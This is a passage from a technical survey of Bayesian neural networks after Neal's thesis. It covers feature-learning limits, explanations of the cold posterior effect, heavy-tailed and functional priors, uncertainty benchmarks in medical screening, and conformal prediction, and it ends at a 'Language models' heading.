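with standard Gaussian vⱼ and step units that each have a one in four chance of stepping between x = 0 and x = 1. Suppose someone observes f(0) = −1 and f(1) = 1 exactly. Under this prior such large outputs are extremely unlikely in a wide network, and the least unlikely way to produce them is for more of the units to step between the two inputs. As H goes to infinity, the share of units that do so rises from 25% before the data to 59% after. Under Neal's scaling it would stay at 25%. Here the hidden layer has learned where the change occurs.

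This works only if the data count for more as the network widens, for example through a noise variance that shrinks as 1/H. If the noise variance is fixed, Hron and colleagues' theorem applies, and the posterior collapses to the flat function along with the prior. But shrinking the variance is hard to defend as a statement of belief, because the noise in the measurements doesn't depend on the size of the network.

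Several recent papers develop limits of this kind. *Beyond NNGP* (2026) uses large deviations theory, which describes how fast the probability of an unlikely outcome falls as the number of random terms grows. The paper treats feature learning as an effect of such unlikely outcomes and reports that the calculated rates accurately predict how finite networks behave. *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) describes each layer of a deep network by a single distribution, from which the layer's units are drawn independently. The data reweight that distribution, as they reweighted the step units in the example.

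A third approach lets the number of training cases grow in proportion to the width. *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies this regime, in which the data can alter the covariance function. Depth can have an effect even in linear networks. The *Lecture notes* (2026) on these theories describe a proof that an infinitely deep linear network with a prior chosen without looking at the data has the same posterior as a shallow one whose prior maximizes the evidence. Depth can therefore serve the same purpose as MacKay's adjustment of the hyperparameters.

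Gradient training has feature-learning limits too, which Yang and Hu described in 2021. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) compares the Gaussian process limit to the "lazy" limit of gradient training, in which the tangent kernel stays fixed. According to the paper, working out how the various infinite limits fit together is important for connecting theory with modern practice.

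### Stable limits and shared scales

Neal himself had kept hidden features by giving the output weights heavy tails. Der and Lee had proved the stable limit for one hidden layer, and in 2020 Favaro and colleagues extended this result to deep networks whose weights all have stable distributions. As in the Gaussian case, a layer-by-layer calculation gives the limit.

That result assumes independent weights, so it doesn't cover the shared random scales that Neal used to link a network's outputs. *Posterior Bayesian Neural Networks with Dependent Weights* (2025) studies a broad class of priors with dependent and possibly heavy-tailed weights, and derives limits for the posterior as well as the prior.

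The paper also cites a recent proof for a simpler case, in which one random variance governs both the output weights and the noise. If that variance has an inverse-gamma distribution (equivalently, if the precision has a gamma distribution), the posterior converges to a Student-t process. This process keeps the convenient matrix formulas of a Gaussian process, but surprising data can widen its error bars. With five degrees of freedom, one observation a single standard deviation from its expected value gives the same error bars elsewhere as a Gaussian process would. If the observation is four standard deviations away, the predicted variance is 4.75 times the Gaussian process's.

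Researchers have now proved the stable limits and the deep Gaussian limit. But Neal's preferred design for two hidden layers, a Gaussian prior on the first and a heavy-tailed prior on the second, rested on his belief about which functions occur in practice. Limit theorems cannot settle whether he was right, because that depends on the problems people want to solve.

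## 2020 to 2026: are simple weight priors the right ones?

Neal examined what functions a prior implied, and he sampled the prior's scales along with the weights. Most people who build Bayesian networks today do neither. They give every weight an independent Gaussian prior with a fixed variance, mainly because it is simple. In 2020 researchers found signs of a problem with the resulting posteriors, and researchers have debated since then whether the prior is the cause.

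### Cold posteriors

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, compared the posterior with sharpened versions of it,

P_T(w | D) ∝ [P(D | w) P(w)]^(1/T),

where T is the temperature. Bayes' rule corresponds to T = 1. A cold posterior has T below 1, and as T approaches zero, all the probability gathers at the highest peak.

The coin example from the start of the thesis shows how cooling changes a prediction. With a uniform prior and two heads in two tosses, the posterior density is 3p² and the predicted probability of heads is 0.75. At T = 0.1, the density is proportional to p²⁰ and the prediction rises to 21/22, or about 0.95. Without cooling (T = 1), that prediction would require 20 heads in 20 tosses. Cooling therefore counts each observation 1/T times. It also narrows a Gaussian prior by multiplying its variance by T. If the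 prior and likelihood express what one believes, this overcounting should make predictions worse on average.

Wenzel and colleagues found that cooling the posterior, by setting its temperature T below 1, improved predictions. They used a minibatch sampler with momentum to train a ResNet-20 on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and a network that reads words in order on 20,000 IMDB reviews. At T = 1, both predicted worse than a single network trained in the ordinary way (which reached 92.22% accuracy on the images). Below T = 0.1, the image network's accuracy and negative log-likelihood both improved markedly, and even at T = 0.0001 it beat ordinary training. For the reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Several earlier papers had also cooled their posteriors without drawing much attention to it, one of them through a programming mistake. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published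 deep Bayesian network that performed well at T = 1.

They first suspected the sampler. On small networks, with data generated from the prior itself, the sampler agreed closely with HMC, and both did best at T = 1. Changing the minibatch size did not remove the effect. More samples would not have helped much either. Extrapolating to infinitely many samples at T = 1 gave the image network a negative log-likelihood of 0.341, which was still worse than the cold posteriors achieved.

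The remaining possible cause of the effect was the model. Networks drawn from the prior tended to assign nearly all the CIFAR-10 images to the same few classes, which is an implausible assumption about photographs. But the effect persisted at every prior variance tested, so changing the prior's scale alone would not remove it.

### Altered copies of the images

The image network had trained on randomly shifted and mirrored copies of the pictures. Izmailov and colleagues left out such data augmentation in their large HMC study. They found no need for cold posteriors and called the effect largely an artifact of augmentation. Turning off augmentation in Wenzel and colleagues' own code removed the cold posterior effect on CIFAR-10.

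Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, worked out why. Suppose there are K possible versions of each image, and the sampler picks one at random whenever it uses that image. On average, its steps then follow the slope of

log P(w) + Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/K) log P(yᵢ | version j of xᵢ, w).

Each version counts for only 1/K of an observation. If the network's outputs for the different versions were unrelated, this would be the same as raising the temperature of the likelihood to K, and cooling to T = 1/K would undo it. If the versions were all identical, the K fractions would add up to one full observation and there would be nothing to undo. Real alterations are somewhere in between, so more varied ones should need more cooling. That is what Kapoor and colleagues found with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, judging by negative log-likelihood:

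| Alterations | Effective number of versions | Best temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Mirroring only | 2 | 1 |
| Random cropping, with or without mirroring | about 100 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| AugMix, a very diverse set | larger still | 0.0001 or lower |

This is strong evidence that augmentation can cause the effect, but it cannot be the only cause. Wenzel and colleagues saw the effect on the film reviews without augmentation, although Izmailov and colleagues, using HMC, did not. Nabarro and colleagues built a valid likelihood for augmented data by averaging the network's outputs over the versions of each image, and cold posteriors still did better.

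### Labels that everyone agrees on

Another explanation concerns how people assemble benchmarks. The students who labeled CIFAR-10 were told that "it's worse to include one that shouldn't be included than to exclude one". Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, modeled this by supposing that S people label each image independently and that an image enters the data set only if they all agree. If the network gives a label probability p, all S people choose it with probability p^S. Cooling to T = 1/S also raises the likelihood to the power S, although it changes the prior too. The correspondence is not exact, because a full treatment would also have to account for the discarded images.

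Aitchison tested the idea on galaxy photographs, each classified by about 50 volunteers. One data set held the 12,500 galaxies on which volunteers agreed most, and the other held 12,500 chosen at random. As the temperature fell, the test error changed by a factor of about three on the first set and by only about 20% on the second. In another test, cooling greatly helped a network trained on 10,000 CIFAR images with one label each, but hardly helped when each image had labels from about 50 people.

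The second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because fifty labels make the likelihood about 50 times as strong, which is nearly the same as cooling the posterior. Aitchison accepts this but replies that a Bayesian should use all the available labels. Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021) raise a stronger objection in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*. CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, are both carefully selected, yet neither showed a cold posterior effect without augmentation. They could produce the effect by simulating many labelers with a trained network, but only if they filtered the test images as well as the training images.

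Kapoor and colleagues claim more generally that the usual likelihood for classification overstates label noise, whether or not anyone selected the images. Suppose there are 100 classes and, before seeing an image's label, every set of class probabilities is equally plausible. By the same calculation as for the coin, one label raises the expected probability of that class from 1/100 to 2/101, or about 2%. At T = 0.01 the label counts 100 times, and the probability rises to 101/200, or 50.5%. Even that is too cautious for a training image in a benchmark with almost no wrong labels. A real network's prior ties different images together, so its confidence can be much higher or lower than these figures.

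In regression, the user can specify how noisy the targets are by setting the noise variance σ². Classification has no such setting, so Kapoor and colleagues added one through a prior that favors confident predictions at the training images without favoring any particular class. In the idealized example with 100 classes, a setting of 0.01 gives 50.5% confidence with no cooling. With a setting of 0.000001, a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 hardly depended on temperature, even with augmentation, while the standard model did best at T = 0.001. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) describes another prior of this type that nearly matches a cold posterior.

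If changing the prior can have the same effect as cooling, cold posteriors are not very distinct from ordinary ones. Adlam, Snoek and Smith showed in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (2020) that the two are equivalent in Gaussian process regression. Cooling multiplies both the prior covariance and the noise variance by the temperature T, which shrinks the error bars without changing the mean prediction. Choosing T on validation data therefore amounts to fitting hyperparameters, much as MacKay did with the evidence.

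### Evidence against the prior

The likelihood has one factor for each training case, but the prior enters only once, so a bad prior should do the most harm when data are scarce. Noci and colleagues trained networks on random subsets of 4,096 to 32,768 SVHN images, without augmentation. They found no cold posterior effect with the full data set, but the subsets produced one that grew stronger as the subsets got smaller. Aitchison's theory predicts no such trend, since a random subset is labeled as carefully as the full data set.

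They saw the same trend on an artificial problem with two round clusters of points, where the best boundary is a straight line. With 32 points, the boundary at T = 1 was visibly more complicated than the one at T = 0.01. This challenges Neal's position that a small data set is no reason to use a simple model. But his argument depends on a prior that reflects someone's actual beliefs, and a default Gaussian prior on every weight may put too much probability on complicated functions.

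Wilson and Izmailov are less worried. They found that with a better choice of variance, the prior no longer puts every image in the same few classes. They would also be surprised if T = 1 were usually best, because no model of real photographs is exactly right.

### The approximation as a cause

The effect can arise even when inference is exact, for example in Gaussian process regression if the model overstates the noise. Recent work has found that some approximations also create it by themselves. In *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) studied linear regression with a correct prior and likelihood. They proved that, averaged over inputs like the training data, the error bars from variational methods with independent Gaussians are at least as wide as the exact ones, even though these methods have a reputation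 for overconfidence.

The narrow ridge with a correlation of 0.98 shows how both can be true. Independent Gaussians greatly understate the uncertainty in the sum of the two weights, but they give the difference a standard deviation of 0.28 instead of 0.20. The ridge is narrow along the difference because the training inputs varied mainly in the direction that constrains it, and predictions for similar inputs will depend on it too. Cooling to T = 0.5 halves the variance, which brings the standard deviation of the difference down to 0.20, but it makes the error bars even more overconfident for unfamiliar inputs whose predictions depend on the sum.

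The broadest recent comparison is by Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*. They tested seven approximate methods on three image collections without data augmentation, using Gaussian, Laplace, Student-t and Cauchy priors and temperatures from 1 down to 0.0000001. Results depended heavily on the method, but the prior made little difference, even though the tails of these distributions differ enormously. Variational methods with independent Gaussians needed the most cooling and were the least accurate even at their best temperature. Ensembles whose members repel one another to avoid settling on similar solutions were much less sensitive to temperature and often matched or beat ordinary training.

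These results don't rule out a problem with the prior. Cheng and colleagues kept each prior's scale fixed, and a method that always returns a Gaussian can't reproduce a posterior's heavy tails. Their advice to tune the temperature before trying different families of priors makes sense for people who use such methods, but we can't infer much from it about the exact posterior.

*Priors Matter* (2025) reports that lower temperatures also went with clearly better performance in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its own actions. The tests used a set of simplified video games, with 50 runs per setting. They offer a check on the explanations based on image benchmarks, because nobody selects reinforcement learning data for agreement among labelers.

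So no single cause explains every case. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) considered the cold posterior effect only partly explained, and later work has added a cause without ruling any out. Cooling helps when predictions are less certain than they should be, which can result from augmentation, the likelihood, the prior or the approximation. A network that needs a very low temperature probably has something wrong with it, but the temperature alone isn't enough to identify the problem.

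### Measuring the weights of trained networks

One way to judge a prior is to compare it with the weights that ordinary training produces. In *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021) trained several networks with no penalty on the weights, so that no prior would influence the result. In a fully connected network for the MNIST digits, with 100 units per hidden layer, the weights had heavier tails than a Gaussian and came close to a Laplace distribution, whose density falls off exponentially on both sides. About one Laplace weight in 290 lies more than four standard deviations from zero, compared with one in 16,000 for a Gaussian.

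Convolutional networks departed from the standard prior in another way. Their filters are small grids of weights, typically three by three, and neighboring weights tended to be similar. In a ResNet-20, these correlations grew stronger toward the output and the tails of the weight distributions became lighter. The weights in the later layers were nearly Gaussian.

Fortuin and colleagues then built both features into priors and sampled the posteriors with a minibatch method. In fully connected networks, Laplace and Student-t priors almost always gave a lower test error than Gaussian ones, and the cold posterior effect disappeared or reversed. Calibration and the detection of unfamiliar images did not consistently improve. For convolutional filters, they used a Gaussian prior in which the correlation between two weights is exp(−d), where d is their distance in the grid, so adjacent weights have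 a correlation of 0.37. This prior improved classification in ResNets but made the cold posterior effect slightly stronger. A better prior can evidently need more cooling, so the effect is a poor measure of a prior's quality.

The results give Neal's heavy-tailed priors limited support. In the thesis he tried Cauchy priors for the output weights and saw no clear gain over Gaussian ones. He tested them on a robot arm problem whose function is smooth, with no isolated jump or feature for a single large weight to capture, so such priors had little to offer. Fortuin and colleagues used images, and put heavy tails on the weights of every layer. But the Laplace distribution has a finite variance, so in a very wide network it leads to the same Gaussian process as a Gaussian prior. The measured weights have tails between those of the Gaussian and Cauchy priors that Neal compared, and do not show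 that networks need the infinite variance of his stable distributions.

The gains may also be small. Kapoor and colleagues put the cold posterior effect at about 0.25 percentage points of accuracy in one of these experiments, which used pictures of clothing. They also note that the large HMC study found Gaussian priors about as good as heavier-tailed ones. Weights from ordinary training reflect the training method as well as the problem, so they are an uncertain guide to what the prior should be.

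### Pixels that are always black

A default prior can do much more damage when the inputs change. Izmailov and colleagues' HMC samples classified corrupted images surprisingly badly, and a follow-up, *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021), traced this to weights that the training data leave undetermined. (Covariate shift is a change in the inputs with no change in how targets depend on them.)

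In the MNIST digits, some pixels near the edge are black (zero) in every training image. A weight from such a pixel is always multiplied by zero, so it has no effect on the likelihood, and its posterior is the same as its prior. In training with weight decay, however, only the penalty acts on that weight, and it pushes the weight to zero.

This makes no difference as long as the pixels stay black. But suppose there are 100 of them, and their weights have a prior standard deviation of 0.1. If a test image has a white border, so that each of these pixels now has the value 1, then each unit in the first hidden layer of every sampled network receives an extra random input with a standard deviation of 0.1 × √100 = 1. That is enough to push many tanh units from one end of their range toward the other. The network trained with weight decay receives no extra input, and neither do the members of a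 deep ensemble trained the same way.

In a deep network, averaging doesn't correct these errors, because the random contributions pass through several nonlinear layers and the average of many distorted classifications is not the correct one. In a linear model, the contributions would cancel out of the average prediction and only widen its error bars.

Constant pixels are the simplest case. If two neighboring pixels are equal in every training image, the data determine only the sum of their weights, and the difference between the weights keeps its prior spread. With a prior standard deviation of 1 for each weight, an image in which the two pixels differ by 0.5 adds a random input with a standard deviation of 0.35. Neighboring pixels in natural images are often nearly equal, and noise makes them differ.

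One could defend the posterior, since nothing in the data shows that edge pixels are irrelevant, and the weights on those pixels should therefore vary between sampled networks. On this view, the fault is in the prior, which treats a pixel that is never lit in the training data as being as relevant as any other. Neal's automatic relevance determination would not help here, because the data constrain neither the weights on such pixels nor the scale of those weights.

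The proposed remedy, called EmpCov, gives the weights into each first-layer unit a Gaussian prior with covariance

αS + εI,

where S is the covariance matrix of the training inputs and ε is small. Weights get a wide prior in directions where the inputs vary and a narrow one where they don't. With ε = 0.0001, the weights of the black pixels have a standard deviation of 0.01, and the extra input in the example falls from 1 to 0.1. The prior uses the training inputs but not their labels, as Kapoor and colleagues' confident prior does. They call it a partial remedy. It acts only on the first layer, while the outputs of later layers can have dependencies of their own.

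### Priors set directly on functions

People usually have beliefs about functions rather than weights, so a more direct approach is to state the prior as a distribution over functions, most often a Gaussian process, and make the network's prior match it. In *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020), Tran, Rossi and colleagues do this by adjusting the weight prior before using any targets. They draw functions from the network and from the chosen Gaussian process, compare their values at a finite set of inputs, and change the scales of the weight prior to reduce the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. This distance measures how far you would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. Once the match is good enough, they sample the posterior as usual.

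Neal's limit theorem explains why adjusting the weight prior may not be enough to produce a desired prior over functions. In a wide network with one hidden layer and Gaussian output weights, the activation function restricts which covariance functions are possible. *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations* (2025) therefore learns the activation function together with the weight prior, and reports a faithful match to the desired prior with a single wide hidden layer.

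Other methods leave the weight prior alone and penalize the network's outputs during training. They choose a set of measurement points, and if f is the list of the network's outputs there and K is the Gaussian process's covariance matrix for those points, the penalty is

½ fᵀ K⁻¹ f.

Under the covariance function exp(−d²/2), the outputs at two points 0.1 apart have a correlation of 0.995. Outputs of 1 and 1 incur a penalty of 0.5, while outputs of 1 and −1 incur a penalty of about 200. The network can still fit such a jump, but only if the data strongly support it.

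The penalty acts directly only at the measurement points, so their placement matters. *Function-Space Priors for Bayesian Neural ODEs with Application to Vessel Trajectory Prediction* (2026) places them where ships usually travel, with extra points near turns and slowdowns. *Simulation Priors for Data-Efficient Deep Learning* (2025) takes its prior functions from a simulator instead of a Gaussian process.

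Tran and colleagues reported large and consistent improvements over other priors when they combined theirs with minibatch sampling. According to *laplax*, a version for the Laplace approximation gives well-calibrated epistemic uncertainty when prior knowledge is available, and a periodic prior improved predictions in one example. *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs* (2025) cites several studies in which networks with Gaussian process priors were more robust at choosing which experiment to run next. These problems mostly involve functions with a known property, such as smoothness or a period, and it is much harder to write down a covariance function that describes what photographs of cats have in common.

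Neal's old question of why to keep the network at all also applies to these methods. If the network's prior matched the Gaussian process exactly, the network would only be a way to avoid the n³ computation that the exact formula requires. It can improve on the Gaussian process only where the match is imperfect, and these methods don't control how the network behaves there.

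## 2017 to 2026: uncertainty estimates in high-stakes predictions

A better prior or a more accurate posterior is worth the effort only if it improves the decisions people base on the predictions. Many of the realistic tests of this come from medicine, where a doctor can take over the cases that are hard for a network.

### From a probability to a decision

Suppose a network gives each patient a probability p of having a disease. Sending home a patient who has it costs 100, in whatever units the clinic uses. Treating a healthy patient costs 20, and an examination by a doctor, who we assume always gets the answer right, costs 4. The expected costs are

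send home: 100p; treat: 20(1 − p); refer to the doctor: 4.

Sending the patient home costs least if p is below 0.04, and treatment costs least if p is above 0.80. The doctor should see everyone in between.

Suppose the network is overconfident and doubles every patient's log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). It then turns a true chance of 10% (odds of 1 to 9) into a predicted chance of 1.2% (odds of 1 to 81).

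| True chance of disease | Stated chance | Best action and its cost | Action taken and its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.04% | send home, 2 | send home, 2 |
| 10% | 1.2% | refer, 4 | send home, 10 |
| 40% | 31% | refer, 4 | refer, 4 |
| 75% | 90% | refer, 4 | treat, 5 |
| 95% | 99.7% | treat, 1 | treat, 1 |

The doctor now sees only patients whose true chance of illness is between 17% and 67%. If 1,000 patients each have a 10% chance, the clinic sends them all home, including about 100 who are ill, and the expected loss rises from 4,000 to 10,000.

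Averaging over plausible networks can prevent such errors. Suppose five networks give a patient probabilities of 1%, 1%, 2%, 6% and 40%. Relying on any one of the first three would mean sending the patient home, but the average is 10%, which is high enough that the patient should see the doctor.

### Three ways to score uncertainty

Expected calibration error compares stated probabilities with observed frequencies. To calculate it, one sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions. If 60% of predictions have a confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.90, and the rest have a confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.60, the error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

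Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that a model can be perfectly calibrated but uninformative if it predicts the overall frequency of each class for every case. In the clinic, such a model would give every patient the same probability.

The log score is the negative log-likelihood used in earlier comparisons, so lower is better. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that predicting the true probability gives the best score on average. For a patient with a 10% chance of disease, a prediction of 10% has an expected score of 0.33, and a prediction of 1.2% has an expected score of 0.45.

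Selective prediction simulates referring the most uncertain cases to an expert and measures performance on the rest. If the uncertainty is informative, performance rises as more cases are referred, whereas random referral leaves it about the same. This test can't detect the overconfidence in the example, because doubling every patient's log-odds doesn't change their ranking by uncertainty. AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, can't detect it either, because the ranking by score also stays the same.

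### Referring retinal photographs

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness, and screening programs look for it in photographs of the eye. In *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection* (2017), Leibig, Allken and colleagues trained networks with dropout on photographs from a public collection of 35,126. They tested the networks on 53,576 other photographs, using the spread of repeated dropout predictions to decide which ones to refer.

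In detecting even mild disease, referring the most uncertain 20% raised accuracy on the remaining photographs from about 87% to at least 90%. Referring 30% raised the AUC from 0.889 to 0.918. On Messidor, a separate French collection that the networks had not been trained on, referring 30% raised the AUC from 0.936 to 0.968.

Leibig and colleagues also tested the same network with dropout switched off, which gives a single probability per photograph. Using that probability to choose referrals worked less well than the approximately Bayesian method, and for mild disease it did worse than random referral until about 30% of cases had gone to the expert. They did not compare the approximately Bayesian method with a standard deep ensemble.

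Leibig and colleagues compared the dropout network with a Gaussian process that took its inputs from the network's last hidden layer. The Gaussian process used a neural network covariance function, the type of formula Williams derived from Neal's limit. It classified about as well as the dropout network when no cases were referred, but did worse once some were. The preferred approximation for the Gaussian process failed to converge, so they had to use a cruder one, which makes the comparison an imperfect test of the two ideas.

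The dropout uncertainty also partly matched medical ambiguity. Some patients had one healthy eye and one diseased eye, so their status was unclear. At one cutoff, such patients accounted for nearly 20% of the referred photographs but only about 8% of the others. The uncertainty was less useful for detecting unrelated images. Everyday photographs of objects and animals did not stand out clearly from the main collection of retinal photographs, because many of the retinal photographs were also hard to classify.

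Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, ran a broader comparison with a larger network, a ResNet-50. They trained it on American photographs to detect moderate or worse disease, then tested it on other American photographs and on 2,929 from India, taken with different equipment. These are some of the AUCs, in percent, for the photographs that stayed with the network:

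| Method | US, none referred | US, half referred | India, none referred | India, half referred | India, 70% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 87.4 | 91.1 | 92.2 | 80.1 | 55.4 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 91.4 | 95.3 | 94.0 | 87.4 | 65.3 |
| Variational, independent Gaussians | 83.3 | 85.5 | 91.4 | 93.8 | 93.0 |
| Deep ensemble of 3 | 90.3 | 91.7 | 94.2 | 91.2 | 67.4 |
| Ensemble of 3 variational networks | 85.4 | 86.3 | 93.2 | 94.9 | 94.2 |

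On the American photographs, dropout beat both the plain network and the deep ensemble. The variational method was worse than the plain network.

On the Indian photographs, the order reversed. Every method had a high AUC before referral, and someone who looked only at those scores might have approved any of these networks for use in India. But for most methods, referring the uncertain cases lowered the AUC, which means that many of the remaining errors were made with confidence. The variational method, the weakest on the American photographs, was one of the few whose uncertainty estimates still helped.

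Accuracy was less affected than AUC. With 70% of the Indian photographs referred, the plain network was right on 85.4% of the rest, compared with 86.2% of the full set, so choosing referrals by its uncertainty was no better than choosing them at random. The deep ensemble's accuracy rose from 87.5% to 90.1%, and the variational network's rose from 84.1% to 92.7%.

In another test, Band and colleagues trained the networks without severe cases and then tested them on severe ones. Dropout reached 100% accuracy when about half the cases had been referred to an expert, while the plain network needed nearly 20 percentage points more referred. The other variational methods did worse than the plain network. So no method was reliably best, and good performance on familiar patients did not predict which method would fail safely on unfamiliar ones.

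### Calibration when the data change

Ovadia and colleagues had already found a similar problem in calibration. They trained image networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then tested them on images altered by 16 types of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each.

Their comparison included temperature scaling, which divides a network's log-odds by a constant chosen on validation data. (It has nothing to do with the temperature of a posterior.) In the clinic example, dividing by two would repair the network completely. The table gives the calibration error for the typical distorted test set and for one at the upper quartile, where a quarter of the sets are worse:

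| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Variational | 0.064 | 0.187 | not tested | not tested |
| Deep ensemble of 10 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

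Temperature scaling gave good calibration on undistorted images, but the constant that suits the validation images is wrong for badly distorted ones. On a set of 37 million online advertisements, the network was worse calibrated under shift with temperature scaling than without it.

Both Bayesian approximations beat the plain network on CIFAR-10, but the deep ensemble was best overall. Doubling the width of a single network didn't help, so the ensemble's advantage did not come from having more weights. The variational method did best only on the MNIST digits, where it had the lowest accuracy on normal images but performed best when Ovadia and colleagues rotated or shifted them. The team found it hard to make the method work on larger problems, and it performed poorly throughout on the advertisements.

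Even the ensembles could be overconfident. In a test on bacterial DNA sequences, some from classes absent in training, the best method was right on fewer than 65% of the predictions it made with at least 90% confidence.

### Two hundred opinions on one patient

Dusenberry, Tran and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing the Role of Model Uncertainty for Electronic Health Records*, asked whether uncertainty about a network's weights matters for individual patients. They trained 200 networks, differing only in their random seeds, to predict whether a patient would die in hospital, using the records of 46,520 people admitted to intensive care at a Boston hospital.

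The networks performed almost equally well by the usual measures. Their AUCs averaged 0.862 with a standard deviation of 0.003, and each was well calibrated. But their predicted chances of death for the same patient differed by as much as 57.5 percentage points. Even when Dusenberry and colleagues set each network's threshold to identify 70% of the deaths, the networks flagged different patients, so the decision for some patients depended on the choice of seed.

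Dusenberry and colleagues argue that giving a doctor only the average would hide this. For a choice with fixed losses, like the one in the clinic, only the average matters, because the expected loss depends on nothing else. A patient for whom every network predicts 10% should get the same treatment as one for whom the predictions differ but average 10%. Disagreement is useful for other decisions. It can show which kinds of patient the training data lack and help a doctor decide how far to trust the prediction when it conflicts with their own judgment.

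They also trained variational networks with distributions over different groups of weights. These are the results on test patients from the Boston data, where precision-recall is a measure suited to rare outcomes and higher is better:

| Method | Precision-recall | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| One network, on average | 0.389 | 0.209 |
| Ensemble of 200 | 0.392 | 0.205 |
| Variational, input embeddings only | 0.398 | 0.206 |
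| Variational, all weights | 0.383 | 0.210 |

The embeddings are the weights that turn each drug, test or word into a list of numbers. A network in which only these weights were random performed about as well as the ensemble, with 7.2 million parameters instead of 1.2 billion. On a second set of records, from hospitals across the United States, the fully variational network had the best precision-recall score, 0.228 compared with 0.220 for the ensemble. A Bayesian method could match an ensemble with far less computation, but Dusenberry and colleagues found no fixed rule for which weights to make random.

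### How close these tests come to Neal's method

None of these four studies ran HMC, so they test approximations rather than the exact averaging that Neal proposed. Band and colleagues cite the thesis for the idea that a distribution over weights gives a distribution over functions, and for a prior whose standard deviation is √(2/n) for a unit with n inputs, which follows Neal's scaling with width. But in some of their variational networks, they set the prior's mean equal to that of the fitted distribution, so training penalized only the spread of the fitted distribution. Such a prior no longer expresses a belief held before seeing the data.

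Leibig and colleagues took their method from Gal and Ghahramani, who connected dropout to Gaussian processes and cited Neal's limit. Ovadia and colleagues do not cite Neal. They credit the Laplace approximation to MacKay and variational inference to Graves and Blundell, and they classify deep ensembles as non-Bayesian. Variational inference and dropout therefore share a Bayesian framework with Neal's work, while deep ensembles also aim to estimate uncertainty but have a different origin.

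Better sampling would not necessarily have changed the results. In Izmailov and colleagues' tests, HMC itself did badly on corrupted images because the training data left some weights undetermined.

### Conformal prediction

All the methods so far derive uncertainty estimates from the model itself. Conformal prediction instead measures the model's errors on cases held out of training and uses them to set the width of the error bars. It needs no prior, posterior or assumption about the form of the noise.

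*Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) sets out the recipe for numerical targets. *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) starts from a trained model f and n calibration cases:

1. Compute the absolute error |y − f(x)| for each calibration case.
2. Sort the errors and take the one at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Call it q.
3. For a new input x, predict the interval f(x) − q to f(x) + q.

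The interval contains the true target with probability at least 1 − α. With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest calibration error. If the new case's error is ranked with those 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the smallest 90. This holds however bad the model is, although a bad model gets wide intervals.

The argument assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable. The assumption does not hold when a network is calibrated on American patients and used on Indian ones, so conformal prediction offers no general protection against the failure that Band and colleagues found.

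*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the general version, which replaces the absolute error with any score of how badly an answer fits a case. For a diagnosis, the result is a set of possible answers, and a clinic could refer every patient whose set contains both "healthy" and "diseased". The score can also come from a Bayesian neural network. For example, dividing each error by the network's standard deviation for that prediction gives wider intervals where the network is less certain.

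The guarantee holds on average over patients and possible calibration sets, not for each individual patient. Suppose 90% of patients have a common form of a disease and the intervals cover 95% of them, while the rest have a rare form and the intervals cover only 45%. Overall coverage is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%, as guaranteed, but that figure is badly misleading for a patient with the rare form. True coverage also depends on which calibration cases are used, and with 99 of them it typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points.

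In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019), Barber, Candès and colleagues explain that exact guarantees for individuals are impossible without assumptions about the data's distribution. The only exception, according to *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024), is the trivial solution of predicting every possible answer. Barber and colleagues therefore look for weaker guarantees that are still useful.

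A Bayesian predictive distribution applies to the individual case, given all the information supplied to the model about it. But its accuracy depends on the prior and the likelihood, which a user can seldom verify. A user with many recent cases from the same population can check coverage directly and has good reason to use conformal prediction. If there are few cases or the population is changing, the user has to rely on the model.

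### Language models

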